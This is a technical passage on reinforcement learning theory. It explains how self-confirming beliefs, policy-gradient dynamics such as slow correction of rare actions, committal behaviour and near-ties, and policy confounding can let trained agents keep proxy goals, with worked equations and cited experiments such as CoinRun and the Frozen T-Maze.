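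In another of their examples, acting on a mistaken belief reveals the mistake. A ruler takes a quarter of the peasants' corn in peacetime and all of it in wartime. An economist infers from the tax records that taking all of it every year would raise more revenue, and the ruler follows this advice. The peasants respond by eating their seed corn instead of planting it, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler finds out that the advice was bad.

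Experiments that change one thing at a time can also mislead. Fudenberg and Levine describe an international agency that has two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. The agency concludes that a country without monopolies gets nothing, while a country with them has an average welfare of 3.3. If both countries refused at once, the investor would stay in both, and welfare in each would be 4. An agent that departs from its usual behaviour one action at a time could make the same mistake when the better strategy requires changing two actions at once.

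Patience removes some of these false beliefs. In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, also from 1993, Levine and Fudenberg showed that if players live long and are very patient, their long-run behaviour approximates a Nash equilibrium. But *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005) found that even patient players may keep false beliefs about situations two or more steps away from normal play.

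"Superstition and Rational Learning" takes its example from the Code of Hammurabi, under which an accused person had to leap into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house, and if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law assumed that the guilty were more likely to drown. Patient young people would soon disprove a belief that lightning strikes criminals, by committing a few crimes and seeing what happened. The river belief is harder to disprove. Crime is rare because criminals are accused and punished, so accusers seldom get a chance to test whether a false accusation would work. Even then, they have little reason to risk it, because they may never use what they learn.

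The CoinRun side room has a similar structure. The agent departs from its routine once by entering the room, and again by going for the coin inside instead of running to the far wall. An agent that rarely enters the room gains little by learning how to behave there.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people can lose money because of untested beliefs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers lost three to five times as much from not knowing which offers others would accept as responders lost from knowingly rejecting money. Participants typically play only ten or so rounds, though, so this doesn't show that untested beliefs are permanent. The theory has also needed a correction, because Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent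 Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to a 1993 theorem about when a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium.

### An ideal agent with a bad prior

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It starts with a prior over all computable environments, updates it by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it exactly, but it is useful here because its failures cannot come from limited computing power or from too narrow a set of hypotheses.

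Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can get stuck on almost any behaviour. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any computable policy $\pi$ and any small threshold $\varepsilon$, there is a prior under which AIXI keeps following $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$. They call this a dogmatic prior.

The construction starts from an ordinary mixture of environments, $\xi$, and adds an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ pays zero for ever. The prior weights $\nu$ and $\xi$ in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows $\pi$, so this ratio never changes. A deviation earns nothing if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most

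$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

The agent expects more reward from following $\pi$ than from deviating, so it never deviates. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it gets only a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half.

Leike and Hutter chose this prior to produce the failure, and they regard the kind of universal computer that would generate it as unnatural. The theorem therefore shows that ideal reasoning does not protect an agent from a self-confirming belief, but not how often such a belief would arise. The agent's estimate of the value of its own policy still converges to the truth, which is the counterpart of closed-loop identification.

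Agents with very short or very long horizons can avoid this trap. An agent that cares only about the next reward still succeeds at predicting bits, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect it. An agent whose horizon keeps growing eventually behaves optimally in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent. In other cases, the agent needs to explore more than its beliefs recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it would pick $\xi$ about one time in a hundred. If it then deviated from $\pi$ and received any reward, it could rule out $\nu$. Leike and Hutter warn that enough exploration to guarantee good long-run behaviour can require actions that the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

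### Neural policies without explicit beliefs

The results apply most directly to agents that learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what each action will lead to. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) note that systems such as DreamerV3 fit the world model to real experience and then train the policy only on imagined experience from that model, much as in certainty equivalence. They adapted Kumar and Becker's remedy by adding a training term that pushes imagined transitions towards higher rewards. On a standard set of Atari games with limited experience, this raised DreamerV3's mean score from 97% to 153% of the human reference level. It also nearly doubled the return on Private Eye, a game with sparse rewards, but only equalled DreamerV3's score on Montezuma's Revenge. The gains are consistent with the original model being too pessimistic about untried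 actions, but higher scores alone cannot show that self-confirming errors were the cause.

A PPO agent has no model of its surroundings and no likelihood ratio. Its nearest equivalent to an irrefutable false belief is the state of the agent that always goes right, whose usual behaviour earns what its critic predicts. Fudenberg and Levine note that learners who track only the rewards of their actions can behave much like learners with explicit beliefs. However, the exact condition fails because the policy seldom rules out an action completely. Escaping the trap is therefore logically possible, and how long it takes depends on how quickly the agent samples the other actions and learns from them.

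In the Bayesian examples, the agent's belief about an untried action does not change, but a neural network shares weights across situations, so training on visited ones can change its outputs for unvisited ones. In the frozen-copy experiment of Ostrovski and colleagues, this drift made the learner overrate actions it had no good data on. An agent that controls its own behaviour would try those actions, so drift may sometimes act as crude exploration.

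Sharing can also spread corrections from one situation to another. Training on the few CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins changed how agents behaved in unseen test levels, so an agent might learn that coins matter without ever entering the side room. Or it might learn to run right in the levels outside and do the same in that room. The theorems don't determine which will happen, because that depends on which features the network learns to rely on.

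Even without neural networks, optimism and patience can also fail to correct a false belief. In the version of CoinRun with a side door, the main path ends in a coin, so "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same return from the start of the level. Both hypotheses fit the agent's experience and give the same best achievable reward, so an optimistic agent has no reason to prefer the true one, and a patient agent gains nothing by finding out which is right. The mistake is harmless in the control theorists' sense as long as every run starts at the usual place. It reduces reward only when someone places the agent inside the room.

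## How slowly policy gradients correct an action that is rarely tried

An agent with a proxy goal will occasionally do what the intended goal requires, but whether that changes the policy within a realistic training run depends on the learning rule. With policy gradient methods such as PPO, the agent learns most slowly about the actions it has almost stopped taking. When the updates are estimated from samples, the agent can also stop taking a good action by chance.

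### The two weights in the policy gradient

These methods rest on the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Let $w$ be the policy's weights and $J$ the expected return from the start of an episode. Then

$$\nabla_w J = \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla_w \log \pi(a \mid s)\; q_\pi(s,a).$$

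Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ in an episode, with later visits discounted. The formula has no term for how changing the policy affects those visits, so an agent can estimate the gradient from its own experience.

A policy network usually ends in a softmax layer, which gives each action a score, called a logit, and makes the action's probability proportional to $e^z$, where $z$ is the logit. For the logit of one action in one state, the theorem reduces to

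$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z(s,a)} = d_\pi(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A_\pi(s,a).$$

The advantage, $A_\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The policy gradient multiplies it by two weights that depend on the agent's own behaviour: how often the agent visits the state, and how often it takes the action there. If the agent visits a state once in a thousand episodes and takes the better action once in 10,000 visits, the weights shrink the advantage by a factor of ten million.

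REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, samples an action and divides the update by that action's probability. Sutton and colleagues explain that the division corrects for the oversampling of preferred actions. But it doesn't speed up the correction of a rarely tried action, because it makes the sampled updates average out to the exact gradient, which already contains both weights.

### Twenty thousand units against ten

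Suppose a state has two actions, and the better one pays 0.5 more than the other. A single logit $z$ sets the probability of the better action, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Earlier training has pushed $p$ down to 0.0001, which corresponds to $z = -9.21$. Under exact gradient ascent, the logit rises at the rate $0.5\,p(1-p)$. Each small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.5\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

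The time for $p$ to climb from $p_0$ to one half is

$$T = \frac{1}{0.5}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right],$$

which comes to about 20,000 units for $p_0 = 0.0001$. One unit is one update with a step size of 1, or 100 updates with a step size of 0.01.

A supervised learner that starts from the same logit and receives the right answer at every step minimizes the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, so its logit rises at the rate $1-p$. This gives $dp/dt = p(1-p)^2$, and $p$ reaches one half after about 10 units of time.

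| Starting probability of the better action | Policy gradient | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 216 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 2,026 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 20,035 | 10.2 |
| 0.000001 | 2,000,053 | 14.8 |

The policy gradient's rate of change is $0.5p$ times the supervised learner's. The 0.5 is the reward gap, which only doubles the time. The $p$ is the theorem's second weight, which is how often the agent takes the better action. The supervised learner doesn't have this factor because it receives the label whatever it would have chosen. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability therefore multiplies the policy gradient's time by about ten, but adds only 2.3 units to the supervised learner's.

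Raising $p$ from 0.0001 to 0.0002 takes half of those 20,000 units. After 15,000 units $p$ is still only 0.0004, while the final increase from 0.01 to one half takes 216 units. The agent's average reward would look flat for about 99% of the run and then jump, so a flat reward curve doesn't prove that the agent has finished learning.

The time also grows in inverse proportion to the reward gap. A proxy that costs 0.02 instead of 0.5, much like the detour for a surplus key, would take about 500,000 units to correct from the same starting point. If the proxy and the intended goal earn exactly the same, the advantage is zero and the gradient gives no reason to change at all. (The advantage also affects which features a network comes to rely on, a separate way in which habits can preserve a proxy.)

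In real training, unlike in this example, shared weights can move the logit in either direction even when the agent doesn't visit the state. Most current optimizers also rescale each weight's gradient, which can speed up the correction when the exact gradient is small but steady. Neither effect produces samples of an action the agent isn't taking.

### When one rare action lies behind another

The first weight, the number of visits, can shrink while the agent is learning. Suppose the main path in a CoinRun level pays 0.5, and a side door leads to a room where the coin pays 1. The agent goes through the door with probability $q$. Once inside, it goes for the coin with probability $p$ and otherwise runs past it and earns nothing. With a separate logit for each choice, exact gradient ascent gives

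$$\frac{dp}{dt} = q\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q^2(1-q)^2\,(p - 0.5).$$

If both probabilities start at 1%, a trip through the door earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.5 on the main path. Training therefore makes the agent use the door less, even though the best possible behaviour goes through it, and fewer visits slow its learning about the coin. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that by the time $p$ reaches one half, $q$ has fallen to about $10^{-23}$ and more than $10^{23}$ units have passed. An agent that always started inside the room would reach the same $p$ in 108 units.

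This is an extreme case of the accuser's problem under the Code of Hammurabi, except that the agent has no false belief about the room. The door really is a bad choice for an agent that will ignore the coin behind it, and the gradient measures each action's value with the rest of the policy held fixed.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved that delays of this general kind can compound. They built a chain of states with at most three actions each, started episodes uniformly across all states, gave every action the same initial probability, and assumed exact gradients. Even so, gradient ascent can need at least

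$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

iterations to bring the average shortfall in value down to 0.07, where $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ fixed constants. The growth comes from a recursion. Each main state in the chain takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it. If one state needed 1,000 iterations, the next three in that sequence would need about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

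The chain is designed to be difficult and the theorem's constants are unspecified, so the theorem can't be used to predict how long correction would take in a game like CoinRun. It shows that neither a sensible starting policy nor a varied set of starting states guarantees quick correction. Sampling noise can't explain the slow correction in the theorem, because the learner uses the exact gradient.

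### Faster updates and commitment

The natural policy gradient variant avoids the slow start by rescaling each update according to how much a change in the parameters changes the action probabilities, which cancels the second weight. In the one-logit example, the logit rises at a steady 0.5 per unit and goes from −9.21 to 0 in about 18 units instead of 20,000. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) that with exact gradients, the number of iterations natural policy gradient needs to reach a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states or actions. Researchers often treat PPO as a practical descendant of natural policy gradient.

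An agent that learns from samples doesn't get this speed for free. When it takes action $a$, sampled natural gradient moves that action's logit by the step size times

$$\frac{r - b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $b$ the baseline, a reference value subtracted from the return. An action with a probability of 0.0001 gets no update for about 10,000 tries and then an enormous one. The average is correct, but a single run may never last long enough, or be lucky enough, to include the large update.

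*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested sampled natural policy gradient on a bandit with two arms, which had fixed rewards of 1 and 0. With the baseline set to −1, the algorithm was run 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. It settled on the worse arm in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. The rewards had no noise, so a person could have told which arm was better by trying each one once.

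The low baseline causes the failure. The worse arm's reward is 0, which is 1 more than the baseline, so the rule makes that arm more likely. The better arm's reward is 2 more than the baseline, so it gets a larger update, but only when the agent samples it. Whichever arm the agent samples first gains probability, so the agent samples it more often.

If the arms start at even odds and the step size is 0.5, five draws of the worse arm in a row, which happen to 26% of learners, cut the probability of the better arm to about 3%. Another five cut it to about 0.3%. About 24% of learners never try the better arm at all. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour, in which a policy quickly becomes nearly certain to choose one action and then hardly samples the others.

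With a baseline between 0 and 1, every sample moves the policy toward the better arm, because the worse arm's reward is below the baseline and the better arm's is above it. A baseline above both rewards makes each sampled action less likely, so the agent keeps switching between arms and may never settle on one.

None of this affects the average update. In the two-armed example, the average update equals the step size, in favour of the better arm, whatever the baseline. Sutton and colleagues had already shown that any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so researchers used baselines mainly to reduce noise. Chung and colleagues tested whether baselines affect learning only through noise by comparing baselines the same distance above and below the minimum-variance one, which have equal variance.

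The test used three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that chose the best arm with a probability of about 0.6%. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best arm, while some runs with the lower one settled on the arm with reward 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed. That baseline can lie below 0.7, in which case pulling the second-best arm makes the policy more likely to choose it again. The runs that used the policy's average reward as the baseline, which a critic estimates, all moved towards the best arm, though sometimes slowly.

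The critic may therefore help preserve proxy goals. A new critic often starts with estimates near zero, which is a low baseline in a game with only positive rewards. Any early run that collects a reward then reinforces whatever the agent happened to do on the way. Chung and colleagues make a similar point about complex environments, where the first paths an agent finds are probably poor.

The researchers also tested a 10-by-10 grid world with four rooms. The agent started in one corner room, the two neighbouring rooms held goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room held a goal worth 1. Over 50 runs per baseline, policies trained with lower baselines lost their randomness sooner and often got stuck. With the lowest baseline, the agent learned a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. The researchers computed every action's value exactly, so the failures came from which actions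 the agent sampled, not from errors in estimating their values. The agent did better with the highest baselines but still fell short of the best achievable return.

### Separating the sampler from the learner

Chung and colleagues trace the problem to on-policy sampling, in which a bad update produces worse data and the worse data produces another bad update. Their remedy is to let a different policy choose the actions. The update then divides by the probability under that sampling policy, so its average stays correct. They proved that the learner's policy converges to the best arm for any bounded baseline if the smallest sampling probability $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$ satisfies

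$$t\,\varepsilon_t^2 \to \infty.$$

The sampling policy may therefore become more certain over time, but its least likely action must not lose probability as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

Suppose the sampler follows the learner half the time and picks at random otherwise. With two arms, the better one keeps a probability of at least 25%, however strongly the learner prefers the other. The chance of missing it 20 times in a row is then at most about 0.3%. Updates from the better arm also stay moderate, because the rule never divides by less than 0.25. In the failing runs, the better arm's probability can shrink exponentially, which is far too fast to meet the condition.

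The passive agent of Ostrovski and colleagues failed on actions that its data hardly covered, whereas the sampler here has to cover every action. But the proof covers only bandits, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting by sampling probabilities can make reinforcement learning unstable. Even with a minimum probability for each action, the agent may not reach a room at the end of a long series of unlikely choices.

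### Why plain policy gradient cannot fail for ever

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explain why some methods can get stuck permanently and others cannot. They suppose an agent samples the same action at every step and measure how fast the total probability of the other actions shrinks. If it shrinks like $1/t^{\kappa}$, the method has a committal rate of $\kappa$ for that action. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1, while natural policy gradient has an infinite rate because the remaining probability shrinks exponentially.

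A rate above 1 for any worse action rules out guaranteed success. Suppose the policy gives the other actions a total probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The chance of missing them all for $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{1}{t+1}\right) = \frac{1}{T+1},$$

which goes to zero, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. If their probability is instead $e^{-t}$, the corresponding product levels off at about 0.50. Half of the learners in this position never try another action again.

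Mei and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling on any action, including the worst. Their setting has no baseline and only positive rewards, so every update makes the sampled action more likely, as in the experiment with the baseline of −1. For plain softmax policy gradient, they proved that the probability of a remaining shortfall goes to zero. They assumed noiseless rewards, which they described as a significant limitation.

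*Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proved a stronger result without that assumption. In a bandit with noisy but bounded rewards and no two arms with equal average reward, plain softmax policy gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1 for any constant step size. The proof first shows that the algorithm can't keep sampling only one action forever. The update to the sampled action's logit contains the factor $1-\pi(a)$, so the logit grows more slowly as the policy becomes more certain. The algorithm therefore keeps sampling other actions, and in the long run the average advantage outweighs the noise.

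This is the most reassuring result for anyone who hopes that longer training will remove a proxy goal, because it means that a policy can recover from a bad start even with very large step sizes and no added exploration. But the $1/(T+1)$ calculation above shows how long recovery can take. If a policy of that kind has taken the same action for a million steps, it has about an even chance of taking it for another million, and the same holds for any large $T$.

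The simulations in *Small steps no more* show such waits. The researchers used four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ran the algorithm ten times for a million steps at each of four step sizes. All runs with step sizes of 1 and 10 converged quickly. One of the ten runs with a step size of 100 was still far from the best arm at the end, as were three of the ten with a step size of 1,000. Most of the other runs at these large step sizes reached a very small error sooner than the runs with small steps. Another run at 100 made almost no progress for a long period and then recovered, as the theorem predicts.

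Mei and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, an on-policy method with no outside information about which action is best cannot both reach the best policy with probability 1 and have some chance of settling on a policy at a rate faster than $1/t$. They conclude that methods descended from natural policy gradient, including PPO, need several runs with different random seeds because some runs will fail.

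How often PPO fails for this reason is a separate question. Its clipping rule, critic and large batches should make it less likely than a bandit that updates after every draw to commit to an action by accident. But they can't recover an action that hardly appears in any batch.

### Near-ties between a proxy and the intended goal

The bandit result closest to a proxy goal is for a case with one best arm, a second that is worse by a small gap $\Delta$, and many others that are worse by 1. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) proved that unless the step size is as small as about $\Delta^2$, the reward lost in this case can grow in proportion to the length of training. Plain policy gradient soon stops choosing the bad arms, but in doing so it settles on one of the two good arms more or less at random.

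The second weight explains why. Suppose the best arm gives a reward of 1 and has a probability of 10%, the runner-up gives 0.998 and has a probability of 20%, and all the other arms give 0. The policy's average reward is about 0.3, so both good arms have an advantage of about 0.7. The runner-up's logit rises at 0.14 per unit and the best arm's at only 0.07, because the agent takes the runner-up twice as often. Sampling noise decides which arm gets ahead early, and its lead then grows because the agent takes it more often. Once the agent has almost stopped taking the bad arms, the best arm's only advantage over the runner-up is the 0.002 difference in reward. If the best arm's probability has fallen to 1% by then, the one-logit formula gives about 54,000 units to bring it back to one half.

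An agent in CoinRun may face a similar choice early in training. Falling into pits and running into enemies is much worse than either "go right" or "get the coin", and those two may differ only slightly. As the agent learns to survive, it could settle on whichever of the two it happens to have practised more. This is an analogy, because the theorem is about separate arms and a network can represent both goals with shared features.

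Smaller steps avoid the problem in principle. Lattimore proved that the total loss stays modest if the step size is at most $\Delta^2/(8\ln(2n^2))$, where $\Delta$ is the gap and $n$ is the number of steps. For a gap of 0.002 and a million steps, this limit is about 0.00000002, and a million updates of that size would barely move the policy. With only two arms, a step size slightly below the gap is enough.

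Lattimore's analysis replaces the separate updates with a continuous process. He believes this is a good approximation but does not prove it. In a second paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), he proved the positive result for ordinary step-by-step updates. The bad case needs more than a handful of arms, and he doubts that three would be enough.

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee for any constant step size to bandit policies whose arms share features, under certain conditions on the features. These policies are a little closer to neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues gave the first proof that softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy in environments with many states. Their proof assumes exact gradients and starting states that cover the whole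 environment, and it gives no bound on the time required.

Running several copies partly protects against random commitment. Mei and colleagues showed that the number of independent runs needed grows only logarithmically as the acceptable failure rate shrinks. If 22% of runs fail, the chance that five independent runs all fail is about 0.05%. But someone has to pick the best run, normally by its training reward. That works when failed runs earn visibly less, as in the bandit with rewards of 1 and 0. It is much harder when the proxy earns only 0.002 less per step, and impossible when the proxy earns the same reward as the intended goal in every situation the agent still visits.

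## Shortcuts created by the agent's own habits

An agent's habits can also make it lose something it has already learned. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe agents that first learn to solve a task properly, then settle into one way of doing it and stop using information that the task requires. Their training reward stays the same because the habit makes the information redundant, so the loss shows only when something forces them off their usual path. The researchers call the cause policy confounding.

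### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the right-hand end. The agent always sees its location, but it sees a green or purple signal only in the starting cell. Its network receives a stack of past observations, so it can remember the signal. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, -1 for reaching the other goal, and -0.1 for every step.

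An agent that wanders needs to remember the signal until it reaches a goal. But once it has learned a shortest path to each goal, it may always take the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. It can then tell from its location which signal it saw. On the upper route, it can always head for the green goal and be right without remembering the signal. This works only if the two routes do not overlap.

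To test whether agents fall into this habit, Suau and colleagues trained them with PPO in the ordinary maze and tested them in a copy with ice in the middle. The ice pushes an agent from the upper route to the lower one, or vice versa, a detour it could also have taken in the original maze. An agent that remembers the signal can still reach the right goal, but one that relies on its location goes to the wrong one. The trained agents did much worse in the maze with ice.

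The agent gains less from remembering the signal as its habit gets stronger. Suppose the two signals are equally common and the agent takes the unusual route for its signal with probability $\varepsilon$. An agent that goes by location then reaches the wrong goal in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes and gets −1 instead of 1. Ignoring the time penalty, the memory is therefore worth $2\varepsilon$ per episode. This is 1 if the agent picks its route at random, 0.2 if it strays in 10% of episodes, and 0.002 if it strays in one episode in a thousand. Policy gradients correct a gap of 0.002 very slowly, so an agent with a firm habit has almost no incentive to keep the memory or recover it.

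### Information that is redundant under one policy

Suau and colleagues make this precise with a state representation, $\Phi$, which keeps some of the variables that describe a state and drops the rest. A representation is Markov if, in every state, the variables it keeps and the action together determine the reward and the probabilities of those variables' next values. In the maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the signal and the current location.

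A representation is $\pi$-Markov if it meets the Markov conditions in the states that the policy $\pi$ visits, for the actions that $\pi$ takes. If the agent habitually takes one particular route for each signal, its location alone is enough from the first step onwards. An agent that never moves needs no variables, because it stays in one place and always gets the same reward.

In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither affects the other. Here the policy has that role, because it ties the agent's location to the signal it saw earlier. A representation is confounded by $\pi$ if, for some state and action,

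$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of the next step. The do-operator stands for setting a variable by intervention instead of observing it. On the left is the reward that follows when the agent arrives in the usual way. The right-hand side covers every state with the same values of the kept variables, including states the agent never visits. At the green goal, the left-hand side is 1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If an experimenter placed the agent there, the reward could be 1 or −1. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy allows a smaller representation than the smallest Markov one, that representation is confounded by the policy.

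A shortcut can also depend on a variable that the task does not need. If an agent makes the same moves in every episode, its location depends only on the time step, so the agent can ignore its location and choose its moves based on the time step instead. Suau and colleagues connect this to earlier experiments in which agents relied on a game's timer or on clouds in the background.

Relying on the surroundings in this way can be useful. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that searched for a goal in a 13-by-13 grid, with or without a visible path. A simple learner with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. The agents were not specially trained to save weights this way, though not every kind of path let them do so. The T-Maze agent likewise stores the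 signal in its own position, but that record is correct only while the agent keeps to its habit.

### How the shortcut forms during training

Suau and colleagues tested two algorithms, PPO and DQN, in three grid worlds and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. Besides the T-Maze, they used a corridor called Key2Door, where the agent collects a key near the start and then opens a door at the far end. The agent cannot see whether it holds the key. In training it always starts near the key, so it can treat being far along the corridor as proof that it has the key. In the test it starts near the door without the key.

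The third world, Diversion, shows that forgetting is not necessary. The agent sees its column and row at every step, but its best path runs entirely along the top row, so it can ignore the row. The test version has a diversion sign that forces the agent into the bottom row.

In all three worlds, PPO's return on the forced detours first rose along with its training return, then fell as the agent committed to one path. This is direct evidence that further training can create a shortcut. The agent would have tested as more robust halfway through the run than at the end.

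To measure how the signal affected the T-Maze policy, the researchers also gave the network the same history twice, once with the true signal and once with the signal switched, and compared the action probabilities. At the start of training, the signal had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps it had a strong effect in the top right cell, near the goals. By 30,000 steps the effect there had weakened, and by 100,000 it had disappeared, but the effect in the starting cell had kept growing. The agent had learned to use the signal near the goals and then lost the ability.

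Suau and colleagues attribute the loss to forgetting. Once the agent has committed to a few paths, its batches repeat them, and the network no longer gets examples in which the signal matters. A neural network can drop a variable from many states at once, whereas a lookup table would be safe because updating one state's entry leaves the others unchanged.

DQN did not have this problem in its standard configuration. It is an off-policy method that trains on random samples from a replay buffer of past experience. With a buffer of 100,000 experiences, it still performed optimally in both the training and test versions long after finding the best policy. With a buffer of 10,000, its test performance got worse because the buffer soon held only experience from recent, nearly identical policies.

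The large buffer may have protected the agent more easily because the run was short. DQN's rate of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps, and the settings suggest that this was a fifth of the run. A run of 100,000 steps would fit entirely in the large buffer, so the early random actions would have stayed in the training data to the end. In a run of hundreds of millions of steps, any buffer of practical size would eventually discard them. The experiment therefore shows that old, varied experience protects the agent, but not that off-policy learning protects it indefinitely.

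Continued randomness also helped. In the T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer still coped with the ice if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones stopped its test performance from falling after it had found the best policy. Both changes also worked in Diversion, but neither was enough in Key2Door.

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculates how often an agent in a version of Key2Door reaches the last cell before the door without the key. An agent that moves at random lacks the key on about 17% of its visits to that cell, and one that makes the best move 80% of the time lacks it on 0.3%. If a random choice between left and right replaces 20% of an ideal agent's moves, only 10% of its moves are wrong, and the same kind of calculation gives about one visit in 7,000. In a corridor, the agent has to make several wrong moves almost in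 a row to arrive without the key. This suggests that uniform noise easily breaks a correlation when one wrong move is enough, but not when it takes a sequence of them.

### Why subtracting a value estimate helps

PPO usually trains on advantages, with the critic's estimate as the baseline. Suau argues that subtracting this estimate works against policy confounding because it gives rare state-action pairs more influence relative to common ones.

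Suppose the critic uses a representation $\Phi$ that merges several states, such as "in the last cell with the key" and "in the last cell without it". Its estimate is then an average over everything that happens in the merged situation, weighted by how often it happens. Let $P$ be the probability of a particular state and action given $\Phi$, let $Q$ be its expected return, and let $\tilde{Q}$ be the average return of all the other combinations. The critic's estimate is $PQ + (1-P)\tilde{Q}$, and subtracting it from $Q$ leaves

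$$A_\Phi = (1-P)\,(Q - \tilde{Q}).$$

The factor $1-P$ is close to zero for actions the agent almost always takes and close to one for actions it rarely takes. Suau's figures for the last cell in Key2Door show the effect on an agent that cannot tell whether it has the key.

| Chance of the best move | Visits with the key | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
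|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The raw returns are 1 with the key and 0 without it, whatever the policy. An agent that trains on raw returns therefore gets a full-sized update toward going right every time it arrives with the key, and no update when it goes right without the key and fails. An agent that trains on advantages instead, and makes the best move 90% of the time, gets an update about 165 times larger from the rare failure than from the routine success.

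The subtraction does not change the exact gradient, so it helps only because agents learn from samples. A small batch may contain only visits with the key, in which case raw returns reinforce "go right in the last cell" regardless of the key. But the factor can only scale samples the agent has collected, and visits without the key soon become very rare. Much of the benefit may come from the tiny updates for routine successes, which largely preserve what the network learned earlier.

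Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE in the same three worlds, again with 10 seeds. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, whereas agents trained on raw return estimates did poorly in the test versions. After 100,000 steps in the T-Maze, the agents using raw estimates ignored the signal everywhere except at the start and always took the same route for each signal. The agents using advantages still responded to the signal throughout the maze and took a variety of routes. Their data therefore stayed more varied, which would itself have helped to prevent the shortcut.

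These results seem to contradict the earlier paper, in which PPO failed although it used advantages. Suau's explanation is that most implementations of PPO normalize the advantages in each batch, typically by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, in a batch that contains only visits to the last cell with the key, from an agent that goes right 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 for going right and −0.044 for going left. Normalization turns them into about 0.33 and −3, so the push from a routine success grows more than 50-fold. In Key2Door, PPO failed the test with normalization and passed without it. This supports the explanation and means that a common default setting removes the protection that advantages provide.

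Larger batches are another way to include rare cases in an update. They improved the test performance of agents trained on raw estimates in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze. Suau does not claim that advantages guarantee a sound representation. The theorem assumes discrete states and actions, and it requires returns based at least partly on real outcomes. If a network that no longer represented the key also estimated the returns, the formula would not hold in this form.

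### Shortcuts and proxy goals

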